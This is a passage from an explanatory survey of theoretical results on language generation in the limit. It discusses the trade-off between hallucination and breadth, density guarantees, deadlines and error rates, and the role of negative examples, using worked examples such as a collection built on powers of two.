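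The theorem also assumes infinite time and strings of unlimited length, which no real system has. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many languages are possible, so the collection is identifiable and the theorem, strictly speaking, does not apply.

The generator may then need a great deal of data. Suppose the powers-of-two collection stops at a million and the examples arrive in increasing order. After seeing every number up to 900,000, the generator still cannot include 900,001, or any later number that is not a power of two, without risking an error. It can be sure of full breadth only when there is almost nothing left to generate. It would do far better if the examples came in random order, because one large example that is not a power of two proves that all smaller numbers are valid. How serious the problem is for a finite system therefore depends on the data it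 receives, which the theorem does not address.

The most serious objection is that softmax, the function most language models use to compute probabilities, leaves every string in the support. According to a table in Kalavasis and colleagues' second paper, full breadth is possible for every countable collection if the support may contain infinitely many false strings, since the generator can allow every string.

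The error rate need not be high, either. For example, a generator could output an unseen power of two in all but one of every billion attempts, on average, and otherwise pick from all the unseen positive integers, each with some positive probability. It would have full breadth whatever the target, and on average at most one output in a billion would be false, so the theorem sets no minimum rate of hallucination. But if the target is N, almost all the valid numbers will practically never appear. Once errors are allowed, breadth in the sense of support is therefore too weak a goal to be worth much.

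The second paper contains a result that does not depend on zero probabilities. Suppose a generator must score strictly better on the target than on every other candidate, by some measure such as perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts a body of text. This requirement satisfies uniqueness, so no generator can meet it for every target if some language lacks a tell-tale. The difficulty therefore does not come only from judging generators by their support. However, the result has limited practical force, because a score that always singles out the true language comes close to identifying it. The paper also gives the hallucination rate as an example, but there the requirement cannot be met for a simpler reason. Any output that is false under a larger candidate is also false under a smaller one inside it, so the smaller one can never have the strictly lower rate.

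The impossibility results do not rule out a model with some errors and some gaps. Kalavasis and colleagues take experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li as a sign that real models can balance imperfect consistency with imperfect breadth. The experiments tested GPT models on artificial grammars for both the accuracy and the diversity of their output.

The theorem does apply to a softmax model once someone tries to reduce its errors to exactly zero. This requires giving some strings zero probability, for instance by cutting off unlikely tokens, and a program can then check whether a given string remains in the model's support. If the collection is not identifiable, no method of choosing the cutoff from valid examples alone can, for every target, eventually remove every false string and keep every valid one. The theorem does not determine how many valid strings a cutoff must remove, because full breadth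 fails whether one is missing or infinitely many are.

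## How much of the language an error-free generator can cover

A generator fails full breadth if it omits even one valid string, so the impossibility theorem would matter little if error-free generators could always come close. Whether they can depends on how closeness is measured. For most collections of languages, no error-free generator can cover all but finitely many valid strings. Covering a fixed share of them is possible for every countable collection, though the generator may still produce almost nothing from large parts of the language.

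### Missing only finitely many strings

A generator has approximate breadth if its support contains no false strings and misses only finitely many valid ones. Full breadth without errors is impossible for the collection made up of N and every set that omits exactly one positive integer, but approximate breadth is easy. After n examples, the generator can ignore what the examples were and take every integer above n as its support. Once n reaches the omitted integer, if there is one, the support contains no errors and misses at most the first n integers.

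Kalavasis and colleagues showed that approximate breadth is possible exactly when every language in the collection has a weak tell-tale. This condition is a relaxed form of Angluin's. A weak tell-tale of L is a finite set of strings from L such that any smaller language in the collection that lies inside L and contains the set lacks only finitely many strings of L. In the collection above, even the empty set is a weak tell-tale for every language. In the powers-of-two collection, N has none, because every L_m lacks infinitely many integers. The regular languages also fail the condition.

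The impossibility proof uses the same adversary strategy as the proof for full breadth. If the condition holds, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm achieves approximate breadth when it draws from the whole of the last critical language. Once the weak tell-tale of K has appeared, every later critical candidate is a subset of K that contains the tell-tale, so it lacks only finitely many strings of K.

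A guarantee of missing only finitely many strings is weaker than it seems, because the number missed has no upper bound. After a million examples, the generator that keeps only the integers above n omits the first million, which may be the ones people most want.

Charikar and Pabbaraju proposed a different relaxation, exhaustive generation. If the examples stop at some late step and the generator runs on forever, the examples and all its outputs, earlier and later, must together include all of K, and only finitely many of the later outputs may be false. For the collection of sets that omit at most one integer, a generator can do this by counting 1, 2, 3 and so on, making at most one error. Exhaustive generation is possible under the same condition as approximate breadth.

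Unambiguous generation allows both errors and gaps, as long as the support is closer to K than to any other candidate. The distance between two sets is the number of strings that belong to one but not the other. Suppose the target is L_5 and the support, counting the training examples, is L_5 plus the false number 9. This support differs from L_5 in one number and from every other candidate in at least two, so the generator succeeds. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that unambiguous generation is still as hard as full breadth. The uniqueness argument applies because a support cannot be strictly closest to two languages.

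### Generators that must stop changing

A language model's support is fixed once its developers stop training it. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore also studied stable generators, whose support eventually stops changing. Under this requirement, approximate breadth is no easier than full breadth, and both require every language to have an ordinary tell-tale.

For some collections, no stable generator can even settle on an infinite support free of errors. One example is the collection of all subsets of N that omit at most one number. The adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on until the generator's support is infinite, then skips a number in that support that it has not yet listed. If the generator keeps this support, the target is the set that omits the skipped number, and the support is wrong forever. So the generator must eventually move to a different infinite support. The adversary then lists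 the skipped number and skips another in the new support. If this goes on forever, the target is N and the generator never settles.

| Goal | Valid strings it may miss | False strings it may include | What every language needs | What every language needs if the support must settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full breadth | none | none | a tell-tale | a tell-tale |
| Unambiguous generation | finitely many, if still closest to K | finitely many, if still closest to K | a tell-tale | a tell-tale |
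| Approximate breadth | finitely many | none | a weak tell-tale | a tell-tale |
| Exhaustive generation | none, counting examples and earlier outputs | finitely many | a weak tell-tale | a weak tell-tale, or a tell-tale if no errors may remain |

The last entry in the table needs explanation. Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem on stable generators states that exhaustive generation also requires an ordinary tell-tale, but this is right only if the final support must be free of errors. If finitely many false strings may remain, as their definition allows, a generator in the example above can keep N as its support forever, missing nothing and including at most one false string. In their own table of cases, a weak tell-tale is enough for stable generators that miss nothing but may include finitely many false strings.

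At the other extreme, Kalavasis and colleagues define infinite coverage, which requires only that the support be infinite and free of errors. An unstable generator can achieve this for every countable collection, but the definition is met whether the generator covers a tiny part of the language or nearly all of it. Suppose the collection contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of integers from that one upwards. A generator whose support is every integer above its smallest example never makes an error. If the target is the set of all integers, this generator misses infinitely many of them but still covers about half, counting outwards from zero (0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on). A generator that outputs only powers of two also misses infinitely many integers, but it covers almost none. To distinguish these two cases, we need to measure the share of the language that each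 generator covers.

### Density, and why one half is the ceiling

*Density Measures for Language Generation* (April 2025), the first of several papers on the subject by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei, measures breadth along a fixed list k_1, k_2, k_3, … of the strings of K, which might be ranked by importance. If O is the set of valid strings that the generator ever outputs before the adversary lists them, the share of the first n strings that the generator covers is |O ∩ {k_1, …, k_n}| / n. The lower density is the limit inferior of this share as n grows, roughly the level the share eventually stays above. The upper density is the limit superior, roughly the level the share keeps returning to.

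Upper and lower density can differ greatly. Suppose a generator outputs none of the first thousand integers, all of those from there to a million, none from there to a billion, all from there to a trillion, and so on. The share of the integers up to N that it outputs keeps swinging between about 99.9% and about 0.1% as N grows, so its upper density is about 0.999 and its lower density about 0.001. A guarantee on lower density is therefore safer than one on upper density.

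No generator can guarantee a density above 1/2, even if it is given the target language. The adversary always lists the earliest string that neither player has used. If the generator does the same, they take alternate strings, so the generator gets half. (The adversary must eventually list the generator's strings too, but it can do this at increasingly rare steps that don't affect the density.) If the generator may produce C strings for each example, the ceiling rises to C/(C+1), or 99% for 99 outputs per example. The strings the generator misses are training examples, which a real system could repeat.

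The output of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can have density zero, as it does on the powers-of-two collection. *Density Measures for Language Generation* presents two algorithms that work for every countable collection, one with an upper density as close to 1/2 as desired and another with a lower density of at least 1/8. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) closed the gap by raising the guaranteed lower density from 1/8 to 1/2.

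### How half of the integers fits with the impossibility theorem

On the powers-of-two collection, a simple rule reaches the ceiling:

- If the adversary has just listed a number that is not a power of two and that the generator has not already output, the generator outputs the smallest integer that neither player has used.
- Otherwise, it outputs the smallest unused power of two.

Suppose the target is L_i. Every number from 1 to i is valid, so a guess under the first rule can be wrong only once the players have used all of them. After that, the first rule never applies again, because the adversary has only powers of two left. The second rule never produces an error. The generator therefore makes at most one error for any target L_i.

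Suppose the target is N, and consider the first million integers. Each time the adversary claims an unused one that is not a power of two, the generator replies with the smallest unused integer, which is also among the first million unless none are left. So these claims outnumber the integers the generator gets from the first million by at most one. The adversary can also claim the 20 powers of two in that range. The generator therefore gets at least 499,990 of the first million integers, and its lower density is at least 1/2. The same argument, applied to the powers of two alone, gives it half of each L_i.

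The impossibility theorem still holds, because full breadth allows no gaps and the generator misses about half of N. Full breadth is also a property of the support at a single step, meaning everything the generator could output if training stopped there, whereas density is measured over all the strings it outputs in an endless game where correct examples keep arriving. If the examples stopped, the generator would output only powers of two from then on, and these have density zero in N.

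Every generator whose support eventually contains no errors has this weakness on the powers-of-two collection. The adversary can list one L_i after another, as in the proof for full breadth, and so keep forcing the support to be a subset of some L_i even when the target is N. Every such subset has density zero in N.

*Density Measures for Language Generation* contains a general result of this kind for algorithms that name the language they are generating from. One such algorithm names K infinitely often and eventually names only K or subsets of it. But for some collections, every algorithm that does this must also keep returning to languages with a density close to zero. On the powers-of-two collection, for example, the algorithm can name N whenever a new number that isn't a power of two has just appeared, and otherwise name the smallest L_i that fits the examples.

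Developers usually train a language model before releasing it. The guarantee of 1/2 covers a system that keeps receiving correct examples while it generates, but not a model frozen at an arbitrary moment.

### How far the guarantee of one half extends

The algorithm in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* achieves a density of 1/2 for every countable collection by slowing the rate at which Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm considers new candidate languages. The original algorithm considers one more candidate at every step, so it quickly moves to narrow languages. It then loses coverage whenever the adversary lists a string outside its current language, because it has avoided that part of K. The slower version considers further candidates only after it has kept the same language for a waiting time that grows exponentially, and while it waits it outputs the smallest unused strings in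 that language. By the time the adversary causes a loss, the generator has already output many earlier strings, so the number of losses among the first n strings grows only in proportion to log n, which is negligible compared with n.

The ceiling of 1/2 assumes an adversary that reacts to the generator's outputs. If the adversary must fix the order of its strings in advance and the generator can make random choices, the same paper proves that the best guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The fixed-order assumption fits text collected before a model existed, since its writers could not have been responding to the model.

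Density also depends on the order of the list. If the list alternated powers of two with other integers, a generator that outputs only powers of two could then cover half of it. Users may prefer different orders because they disagree about which statements matter most, but *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* shows that a single generator can achieve a density of 1/2 under any finite number of orders at once.

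A more serious limitation is that real text leaves out most truths. Kleinberg and Wei let the adversary list only part of K. If this part has lower density α in K, the best guarantee is α/2. If the examples covered a tenth of the truths, the generator would be guaranteed to cover only a twentieth. The generator can still avoid errors in the limit, but it may never be able to name a candidate that lies inside K. For example, suppose each candidate omits one integer, the target omits an odd one, and the adversary lists only even numbers. The examples then don't show which odd number is missing. Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm instead outputs strings that belong to several candidates at once.

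The guarantee of a density above zero also depends on the collection of languages being countable. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) constructs an uncountable collection for which a generator can stop making errors but can never guarantee a density above zero.

### Sparse holes

A set can have high density along a list and still have large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, give the example of a set that contains every positive integer except those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for each k. It lacks only about 230 of the first two million positive integers, and its density is 1. But the gaps grow without limit, and the one starting at 2^1000 is 1,001 integers long.

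A sparse hole is a large region that contains many valid strings but few of the generator's outputs. Language models represent text as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, so a sparse hole could be a topic or style that almost never appears in a model's output. This is a local form of mode collapse, because the output may be varied overall and still leave out nearly everything in one region.

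Lower Banach density reveals sparse holes in the generator's coverage. For a given window length, where a window is a run of consecutive strings of K, it uses the smallest share of strings that the generator covers in any window. The density is the limit of that share as the length grows. To distinguish the two measures, Kleinberg and Wei call the earlier one, which always starts from the beginning of the list, asymptotic density.

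The rule that covers half of N fails this stricter test. The adversary can list the thousand integers after a million while the generator replies with small numbers such as 1, 2 and 3, so the generator outputs nothing from that window. The adversary can then repeat this in longer windows further out.

A different rule solves the problem. Pair the powers of two in order (1 with 2, 4 with 8, and so on), and pair all other numbers in order (3 with 5, 6 with 7, 9 with 10, and so on). The generator replies to each example with its partner or, if the partner has already appeared, with the smallest unused power of two. It therefore produces at least one number from every pair. In a long window of N, only the few powers of two and the pairs cut off at the two ends can bring its share below half, so the generator covers at least about half of every long window. If the target is L_i, at most one pair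 contains both a valid and an invalid number, so the generator again makes at most one error.

Kleinberg and Wei construct a countable collection on which every generator that stops making errors can end up with a lower Banach density of zero. If windows may start only within some fixed distance of the beginning of the list, 1/2 is still possible for every countable collection, as with asymptotic density. If the permitted distance grows with the length of the window, however slowly, the adversary can force the density down to zero on some collections. Letting the generator produce several strings per example does not help on these collections.

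### The exact local optimum

In November 2026, Kleinberg and Wei determined the best possible lower Banach density for every target in every countable collection whose strings lie along a single line. They call this value b(K).

To see what limits coverage, suppose the target language K contains a smaller candidate A, which contains a still smaller candidate B. The adversary first lists strings of B, as if B were the target, until the generator outputs only strings of B. The adversary then lists a string of A that is not in B, and later a string of K that is not in A. This divides K into three layers: B, the rest of A, and the rest of K. The generator can safely output strings from a layer only after the adversary has listed one from it. So if a window contains m strings of a layer, the generator is guaranteed at most half of them, rounded down.

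Kleinberg and Wei define the pairing score of a window J as the sum of these amounts over all layers D, divided by the size of the window:

p(J) = (1/|J|) · Σ ⌊|D ∩ J| / 2⌋

For a window of 12 strings, the score depends on how the layers divide it:

| Layers in the window | Strings the generator can secure | Pairing score |
|---|---|---|
| two layers of 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1/2 |
| four layers of 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1/3 |
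| twelve layers of 1 | 0 | 0 |

A long chain of candidates does not reduce the generator's coverage if each layer contains an even number of strings. The worst case is a window where every string has its own layer. Before the adversary lists each string, some candidate fits all the examples so far but excludes the rest of the window. A generator that must stop making errors therefore eventually avoids the window, and the adversary lists its strings one by one.

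The adversary can use a chain only if the smaller candidates stay plausible whatever it has already listed. Kleinberg and Wei therefore arrange the chains in trees. At every language in a tree except the last one on each path, and for every finite set of examples from that language, some smaller candidate in the tree still fits. The adversary picks the tree, but the course of the game determines which path it follows. Let c_n(H) be the lowest pairing score that a path H gives in distant windows of at least n strings. Then

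b(K) = lim_{n→∞} inf_T sup_{H in T} c_n(H),

where T ranges over all such trees that start from K.

In the powers-of-two collection, a path can go from N to some L_i but no further, because each L_i has a tell-tale. Every path therefore has at most two layers, and the generator loses at most half a string per window for each layer. In windows of 1,000 strings the score is at least 0.499, and b(N) is exactly 1/2, as the pairing rule shows directly.

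More generally, b(K) is 1/2 whenever K has finite Cantor–Bendixson rank, a measure of how many levels of ambiguity lie below a language. A language with a tell-tale has rank 0. A language without one has rank 1 if some finite set of its strings rules out every smaller candidate except those of rank 0. Higher ranks are defined in the same way. In the powers-of-two collection, each L_i has rank 0 and N has rank 1.

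With infinite rank, b(K) can take any value from 0 to 1/2, and Kleinberg and Wei construct an example for each value. They also prove that a single generator achieves b(K) for every target in the collection at once. So in one dimension, a designer who doesn't know the target doesn't have to accept lower coverage of one possible target to get higher coverage of another.

### Why there may be no single best generator

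The representations inside language models have many coordinates. In two or more dimensions, the windows become boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. Kleinberg and Wei found that the lower Banach density can then be zero even if the collection contains only one language, which means the generator knows the target from the start. On a line, the generator can balance every long window by taking alternate strings. For some arrangements of points in the plane, however, it cannot balance all the rectangles however it replies to the adversary, who can create ever larger groups of valid strings that fill a rectangle and include almost no outputs.

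The rectangles responsible for this have an enormous area but contain very few valid strings. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also consider a filtered density, which ignores boxes with too few valid strings for their volume. With a suitable filter, a single generator can guarantee any density below 1/2 for all targets of finite rank. Guaranteeing exactly 1/2 may be impossible, even when the only candidate is the set of all points on the grid.

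For other collections, guaranteeing a higher density for one target can mean guaranteeing a lower density for others. The November 2026 paper describes a collection in which one generator guarantees a density of 1/4 if the target is a particular language K_0, and another guarantees 1/2 if the target is any other language. If a single generator guarantees x on K_0 and y on all the others, then x + y is at most 1/2. A generator that guarantees 1/2 on the other languages therefore cannot guarantee any positive density on K_0, and one that guarantees 1/4 on K_0 can guarantee at most 1/4 on the rest.

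Roughly, this happens because some targets require outputs spread along horizontal rectangles and others require them along vertical ones. Each small square of four points supplies only one useful output, which can help cover only one direction, and the generator has to choose the direction before the examples reveal the target. The filter does not remove this conflict.

Kleinberg and Wei compare the problem to training a language model for users with conflicting preferences, where developers must decide whose take priority. Their examples are artificial collections in which an adversary chooses the order of the text. They leave open whether the same mechanism explains the neglected topics and styles that researchers find in real models. If it does, better training on valid text could not fill every gap, and developers would have to choose which parts of the language to cover well.

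## What a small, continuing rate of error buys

The density guarantees so far apply to generators that eventually stop making errors, which no real language model does. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues asked how small a share of the target's probability a generator can miss, for a given collection, if it may keep hallucinating at a given fixed rate. Three papers from 2026 answer versions of this question, but they measure coverage along a list of strings in an endless game, not by probability.

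Kalavasis and colleagues showed that allowing finitely many false strings in the support makes full breadth possible only if every language in the collection has a weak tell-tale, so it does not help with the powers-of-two collection. Allowing infinitely many false strings always makes full breadth possible, but most valid strings may then practically never appear. It is harder to determine how many errors it takes to produce valid strings within a reasonable time.

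### Strings with deadlines

Ganju and colleagues treat the order of the list as a ranking, with simpler or more plausible strings first. In programming, for example, shorter programs might rank higher. The i-th string of the target counts only if the generator outputs it by a deadline, step D(i), and before the adversary lists it. If D(i) = i², the tenth string is due by step 100. Timely density is the lower density of the strings that count. Without deadlines, a generator that stops making errors can always reach a lower density of 1/2.

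This guarantee no longer holds when there are deadlines. Ganju and colleagues prove that for some collections, including the powers-of-two collection, every generator that eventually stops making errors has a timely density of zero, however generous the deadlines.

The adversary wins by listing only powers of two for a long time, as if the target were L_1. The generator must eventually stop outputting other numbers, because otherwise it would make errors forever if the target were L_1. Suppose it stops after 1,000 steps. The adversary keeps listing powers of two until step 10^12, when the deadlines for the first million integers have passed. By then the generator has output at most 1,000 numbers that are not powers of two, plus at most 20 powers of two in that range, so it has covered at most about 0.1% of the first million integers on time.

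The adversary then lists 3, stalls for even longer, and continues this way until it has listed every integer. The target is N, and the share of N that the generator outputs on time keeps falling back towards zero. The rule that covers half of N when there are no deadlines also fails. It replies to each newly revealed number with the smallest unused integer, so it eventually outputs many of the small numbers, but too late for them to count. Later deadlines don't help, because the adversary can always wait for them to pass.

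The same argument works for any collection that contains a chain of ever larger languages and their union, provided each language in the chain makes up a negligible share of the union on arbitrarily long initial stretches of the list.

### How many errors a deadline requires

The stalling strategy also shows how many errors a generator must risk. With D(i) = i², the first 1,000 integers are due by step 1,000,000, and only ten of them are powers of two. To cover half of the 1,000 on time, the generator must output at least 490 numbers that are not powers of two while the adversary lists only powers of two. If the target is L_1, all 490 are errors.

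Ganju and colleagues turn this into a general bound called the hallucination barrier. D⁻¹(t) is roughly the number of strings due by step t. If the share of errors among the first t outputs shrinks faster than D⁻¹(t)/t, the timely density is zero on some collections. For D(i) = i², the barrier is 1/√t, which after a million outputs is 0.1%, or about 1,000 errors. The bound gives only an order of magnitude, so the true minimum could be several times higher or lower.

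| Deadline for the i-th string | Scale of errors in the first million outputs | Scale of errors in the first trillion outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100i | 10,000 (1%) | 10 billion (1%) |
| i² | 1,000 (0.1%) | 1 million (0.0001%) |
| i³ | 100 (0.01%) | 10,000 (0.000001%) |

With linear deadlines, the first row shows, the number of strings due grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of errors must grow in proportion too, so the error rate can't shrink to zero. For any deadline function that grows faster than linearly and whose gaps never shrink, Ganju and colleagues give a randomized algorithm with a timely density of 1/2 on every countable collection. Its error rate can follow any curve that falls to zero more slowly than the barrier.

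For the powers-of-two collection, a small change to the earlier rule is enough to meet the deadline i²:

- At steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the generator outputs the smallest integer that neither player has used.
- At every other step, it follows the earlier rule, guessing only when the adversary has just revealed a new number that is not a power of two.

By step i², the generator has made i of these scheduled guesses, so one player or the other has used each of the first i integers. Every integer the generator outputs is therefore output by its deadline. If the target is N, the generator still gets at least about half of the integers, as before. If the target is some L_i, it makes at most √t + 1 errors in t steps. Guessing at every hundredth step would meet the deadline 100i, but the error rate could stay as high as 1% forever.

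The algorithm for all countable collections also mixes safe outputs with guesses. Most of the time it runs a generator that eventually stops making errors and has density 1/2. Occasionally it picks a random candidate from the start of the list and outputs that candidate's first unused string. It considers more candidates over time, so it eventually includes the target. It guesses often enough that, from then on, about ten guesses between consecutive deadlines come from the target. Most of the other guesses may be errors.

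Tighter deadlines leave less room for these guesses, so the algorithm must add candidates more slowly. If the deadline is i^(1+a) and the target is in place s on the list, the algorithm does not start guessing from the target until at least about step s^(1/a). For the deadline i^1.1 and the hundredth candidate, this is step 10^20. A generator can therefore meet the guarantee of 1/2 and still cover almost nothing on time for a very long period. Ganju and colleagues conjecture that an exponent of about 1.618, the golden ratio, best balances the two kinds of delay.

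### Why stopping is a poor measure of accuracy

Generators that stop making errors can still do well on upper density, which measures the level that coverage keeps returning to. Ganju and colleagues prove that such a generator can reach a timely upper density of 1/2 on every countable collection, even if the i-th string is due by step i.

On the powers-of-two collection, a generator can come close to this by switching to unused integers from N whenever the adversary lists a new number that is not a power of two. It starts at the current step number and continues for a thousand times as long as the game has lasted so far, then returns to powers of two. If the target is N, each run covers nearly half of a long initial stretch of the integers on time. If the target is L_1000, the adversary eventually runs out of new numbers that are not powers of two, so the generator makes only finitely many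 errors.

But nearly all the outputs in the last run are false, so by the end of it about 99.9% of everything the generator has produced is wrong, even though it satisfies the definition of a generator that stops making errors. The rule that guesses at steps 1, 4, 9 and so on never stops making errors on L_1000, yet after a million steps its error rate is at most about 0.1%. Anyone choosing between the two would prefer the second, so the error rate over a realistic period matters more than whether the errors ever end.

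### When the examples leave out part of the truth

Even without deadlines, errors can increase coverage if the adversary never lists some of the valid strings. In *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) describe the problem in terms of precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval. Precision is the long-run share of the generator's outputs that are valid. Recall is the share of the target that the generator ever outputs, so it is essentially the same as density. A generator that makes an error only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on never stops making errors, but it makes only about 20 in the first million steps and 40 in the first trillion, so its precision is 1.

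The table shows the recall that Strauss and colleagues guarantee for every countable collection, where α is the share of the target that the adversary lists. Precision is 1 in every case.

| What the generator may do | Recall if the adversary lists everything | Recall if it lists a share α |
|---|---|---|
| New strings only, errors must stop | 1/2 | α/2 |
| New strings only, rare errors forever | 1/2 | the larger of 1 − α and α/3 |
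| Some repeats, errors must stop | 1 | α |
| Some repeats, rare errors forever | 1 | 1 |

If the adversary lists the whole target and the generator must output only new strings, allowing errors does not raise the guaranteed recall. The limit of 1/2 arises because the adversary can list strings before the generator outputs them, and guessing cannot prevent that. If the adversary lists only a tenth of the target, however, allowing rare errors raises the guaranteed recall from 5% to 90%.

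The generator achieves this by occasionally going through all possible strings in order, valid or not, and outputting the next one that neither player has used. It does this so rarely that its precision stays at 1. It eventually outputs every string that the adversary never lists, which gives a recall of at least 1 − α. The rest of the time, the generator runs a version of Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm. The adversary can now list two strings between some of that algorithm's outputs, which lowers the algorithm's guarantee from α/2 to α/3.

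If the adversary lists more than two thirds of the target, the error-free generator has the better guarantee. When the adversary lists 90%, for example, that guarantee is 45%, compared with 30% for the generator that keeps guessing. Errors help most when the examples are least complete, and real training text omits most true statements.

In the last two rows, the generator may repeat some strings the adversary has already listed, as a real model does when it quotes a source. The repeats can be any fixed share of its output, however small. Recall and precision can then both be 1, even if the adversary leaves out most of the target. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because that theorem allows the generator no errors.

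The guarantees on recall don't limit how long coverage takes. Suppose the target is N, but the adversary lists only powers of two forever. A generator that must stop making errors can cover only a negligible share of N, because these examples are also a complete listing of L_1. A generator that guesses at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on eventually covers every integer, but it needs about 2^990 steps to cover the first thousand. If it guesses at steps 1, 4, 9 and so on, it needs fewer than a million. The second schedule makes far more errors if the target is L_1, which is the same trade-off as in the hallucination barrier.

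A more basic objection to counting these guesses as breadth is that a precision of 1 is an average over all outputs, most of which are safe. Only the guesses extend the generator's coverage, and in this example they are either all true or all false, depending on whether the target is N or L_1. A user can't tell which from the examples. If most possible strings are nonsense, going through them in order will also produce far more nonsense than truth. A system with a low overall error rate could therefore be unreliable on the subjects where its guesses add something new.

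### Collections that force a constant error rate

In the results above, the error rate can fall to zero unless the deadlines are linear. Panigrahi and colleagues study collections where it can't fall to zero. They say an algorithm β-generates if the share of steps with an invalid output is at most β in the limit. For β = 0, errors may continue forever as long as their share falls toward zero.

A generator allowed even this small rate of error can succeed on more collections of languages. In one of their examples, the strings sit on a tree that splits in two at every point. A point at depth d holds d strings, and each candidate language consists of all the strings along one endless path. Once the adversary lists a string from a point, every other string at that point must also be valid, so the generator can safely output one. It has to guess only when the adversary has just listed the last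 string at a point, and the adversary can then take the branch that makes the guess wrong. These errors never end, but they become rarer because deeper points hold more strings, and there are at most 1,413 in the first million steps.

Other collections force errors at a constant rate. A simplified version of one of their constructions, with a rate of 10%, puts the strings in boxes of 20, and each candidate omits exactly one string from each box. Suppose that the generator can't repeat itself, but can output strings from one box until none are left and then move to a new one. The adversary takes strings from the same box at the same speed, so the generator gets ten. At most one of the ten is false, but the adversary can arrange for the generator's first output in each box to be false. The error rate is therefore 10%, and no generator can guarantee a lower one.

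Panigrahi and colleagues construct such a collection for every β above 0 and up to 1, so each increase in the permitted error rate makes it possible to generate from some new collection. The extreme case is the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers. The adversary always lists a number larger than any that has appeared so far, and the target consists of exactly the numbers it lists, so the generator never produces a valid string.

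All of these collections must be uncountable, because a generator can stop making errors on any countable collection and still cover half of the target. The languages that computer programs can recognize form a countable collection, so the hierarchy does not establish a minimum error rate for any real system.

Panigrahi and colleagues show that more errors don't always bring more coverage. For any density from 0 to 1/2 and any error rate above 0, they construct a collection for which those are the best achievable values. With such a collection, a generator can't raise the density by allowing more errors or reduce the errors by accepting a lower density.

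### When guessing buys nothing

Panigrahi and colleagues' simplest example where allowing errors doesn't help is similar to the powers-of-two collection. The candidates are now all sets of positive integers that contain the powers of two. A generator that outputs only powers of two never makes an error, but its density may be zero. They prove that no generator can guarantee a higher density, even if it is allowed to get every output wrong.

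The adversary alternates between listing the next power of two and listing the smallest other number that neither player has used. The target is the set of numbers the adversary lists, so every guess outside the powers of two is false. The target still contains at least about a quarter of the other integers, and the powers of two are a negligible share of it.

In the powers-of-two collection, by contrast, guessing works because the validity of one number can reveal the validity of others. Since 1,001 is not a power of two, if it is valid, so is every smaller number. If the target is N, every guess is right. In the larger collection, the validity of one number reveals nothing about any other, so the generator could learn the status of a million numbers and still have no basis for its next guess.

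The example needs an uncountable collection only because the game never ends. Over any period fixed in advance, the adversary can use the same strategy on the countable collection of sets that contain all the powers of two and omit only finitely many other numbers. A generator can eventually cover half of the target, but during that period all its guesses outside the powers of two may be false. Li and colleagues' collection of languages that omit finitely many strings behaves in the same way. They therefore judge generators over a finite period instead of by whether they eventually stop making mistakes.

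The adversary in these examples is unusually hostile because it makes every guess wrong. If coin tosses decided which numbers were valid, about half of the guesses would be right, and a generator could gain considerable breadth with an error rate near 50%. With facts such as strangers' birthdays, a guess would be right about once in 365 attempts. Accepting errors to gain breadth is reasonable when the examples support a general pattern but can't yet confirm it, because a correct guess about the pattern makes many new statements true at once. When each fact is independent of the others, a correct guess adds only one true statement, usually after many false ones. Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether errors can ever increase density when the adversary lists the whole target and there are no deadlines.

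## What negative examples and error detection change

The generators discussed so far learn only from valid strings. The impossibility proof relied on Gold's result that a learner can identify the target in any countable collection if the adversary lists every possible string and labels each one correctly as valid or invalid. The learner picks the first candidate that fits all the labels.

The labels help by exposing overgeneralization. If a guess contains all of K plus extra strings, one of those extra strings eventually appears labeled "false".

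On the powers-of-two collection, the learner can guess N until it sees a false number. Suppose the target is L_1000 and the first false number is 1,500. This rules out N and every L_i from L_1500 upwards, leaving at most 1,499 candidates. The learner then guesses the smallest candidate that contains every valid number seen so far. Once 1,000 has appeared, that is L_1000. If the target is N, no false number ever appears and the learner is right from the start. But it can never confirm its guess, because however many valid labels it has seen, the target could still be an L_i that contains all those numbers.

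One false number is enough in this collection. Other collections may require more false examples, but only finitely many for each target. The valid strings eliminate every earlier candidate that lacks part of K, so the learner needs only one false string for each earlier candidate that contains all of K plus other strings.

Learning that a string is false helps only if the string is true under some rival candidate, which makes it a plausible falsehood. If we added the number 0 to the example and made it false under every candidate, learning that 0 is false would eliminate none of them. Gold's game guarantees enough plausible falsehoods because the adversary has to label every string.

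### Full breadth at an exponential rate

Once a learner can identify the language, a generator can draw from the whole of it. Kalavasis and colleagues use this to show that, with labeled examples, a generator can achieve full breadth without errors for every countable collection of languages. They assume that the examples are random, every possible string has some chance of appearing, and every label is correct. The probability of failure after n examples is then at most C·e^(−cn), where C and c depend on the target language and the distribution.

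Suppose again that the target is L_1000 and the list of candidates is N, L_2, L_3 and so on. The learner names L_1000 once its sample contains the number 1,000 and at least one false number. If 1,000 makes up a share p of the examples and the false numbers together make up a share q, the probability of failure after n examples is at most (1 − p)^n + (1 − q)^n. If both shares are 0.1%, the probability is below 0.01% after 10,000 examples.

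This rate is slightly faster than the almost exponential rate that valid examples alone give for identifiable collections. With only valid examples, the learner takes a vote over batches that have to keep growing, because it can't tell how large they need to be. With labels, the learner can hold back half the data to test the language it guesses from each batch. It then picks the smallest batch size at which fewer than a quarter of the guesses fail. Valid strings alone could not provide this test, because they never contradict a guess that is too large.

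### How closely human feedback resembles labels

After training a language model on a large body of text, developers usually train it further on human judgments of its answers. Kalavasis and colleagues infer that this feedback, which includes negative examples, can be crucial for reducing hallucinations while limiting mode collapse. A fluent answer that a rater marks as false is a useful negative example. But the theorem requires correct labels that eventually cover every string, while real feedback is finite, contains mistakes and mostly covers answers the model already produces.

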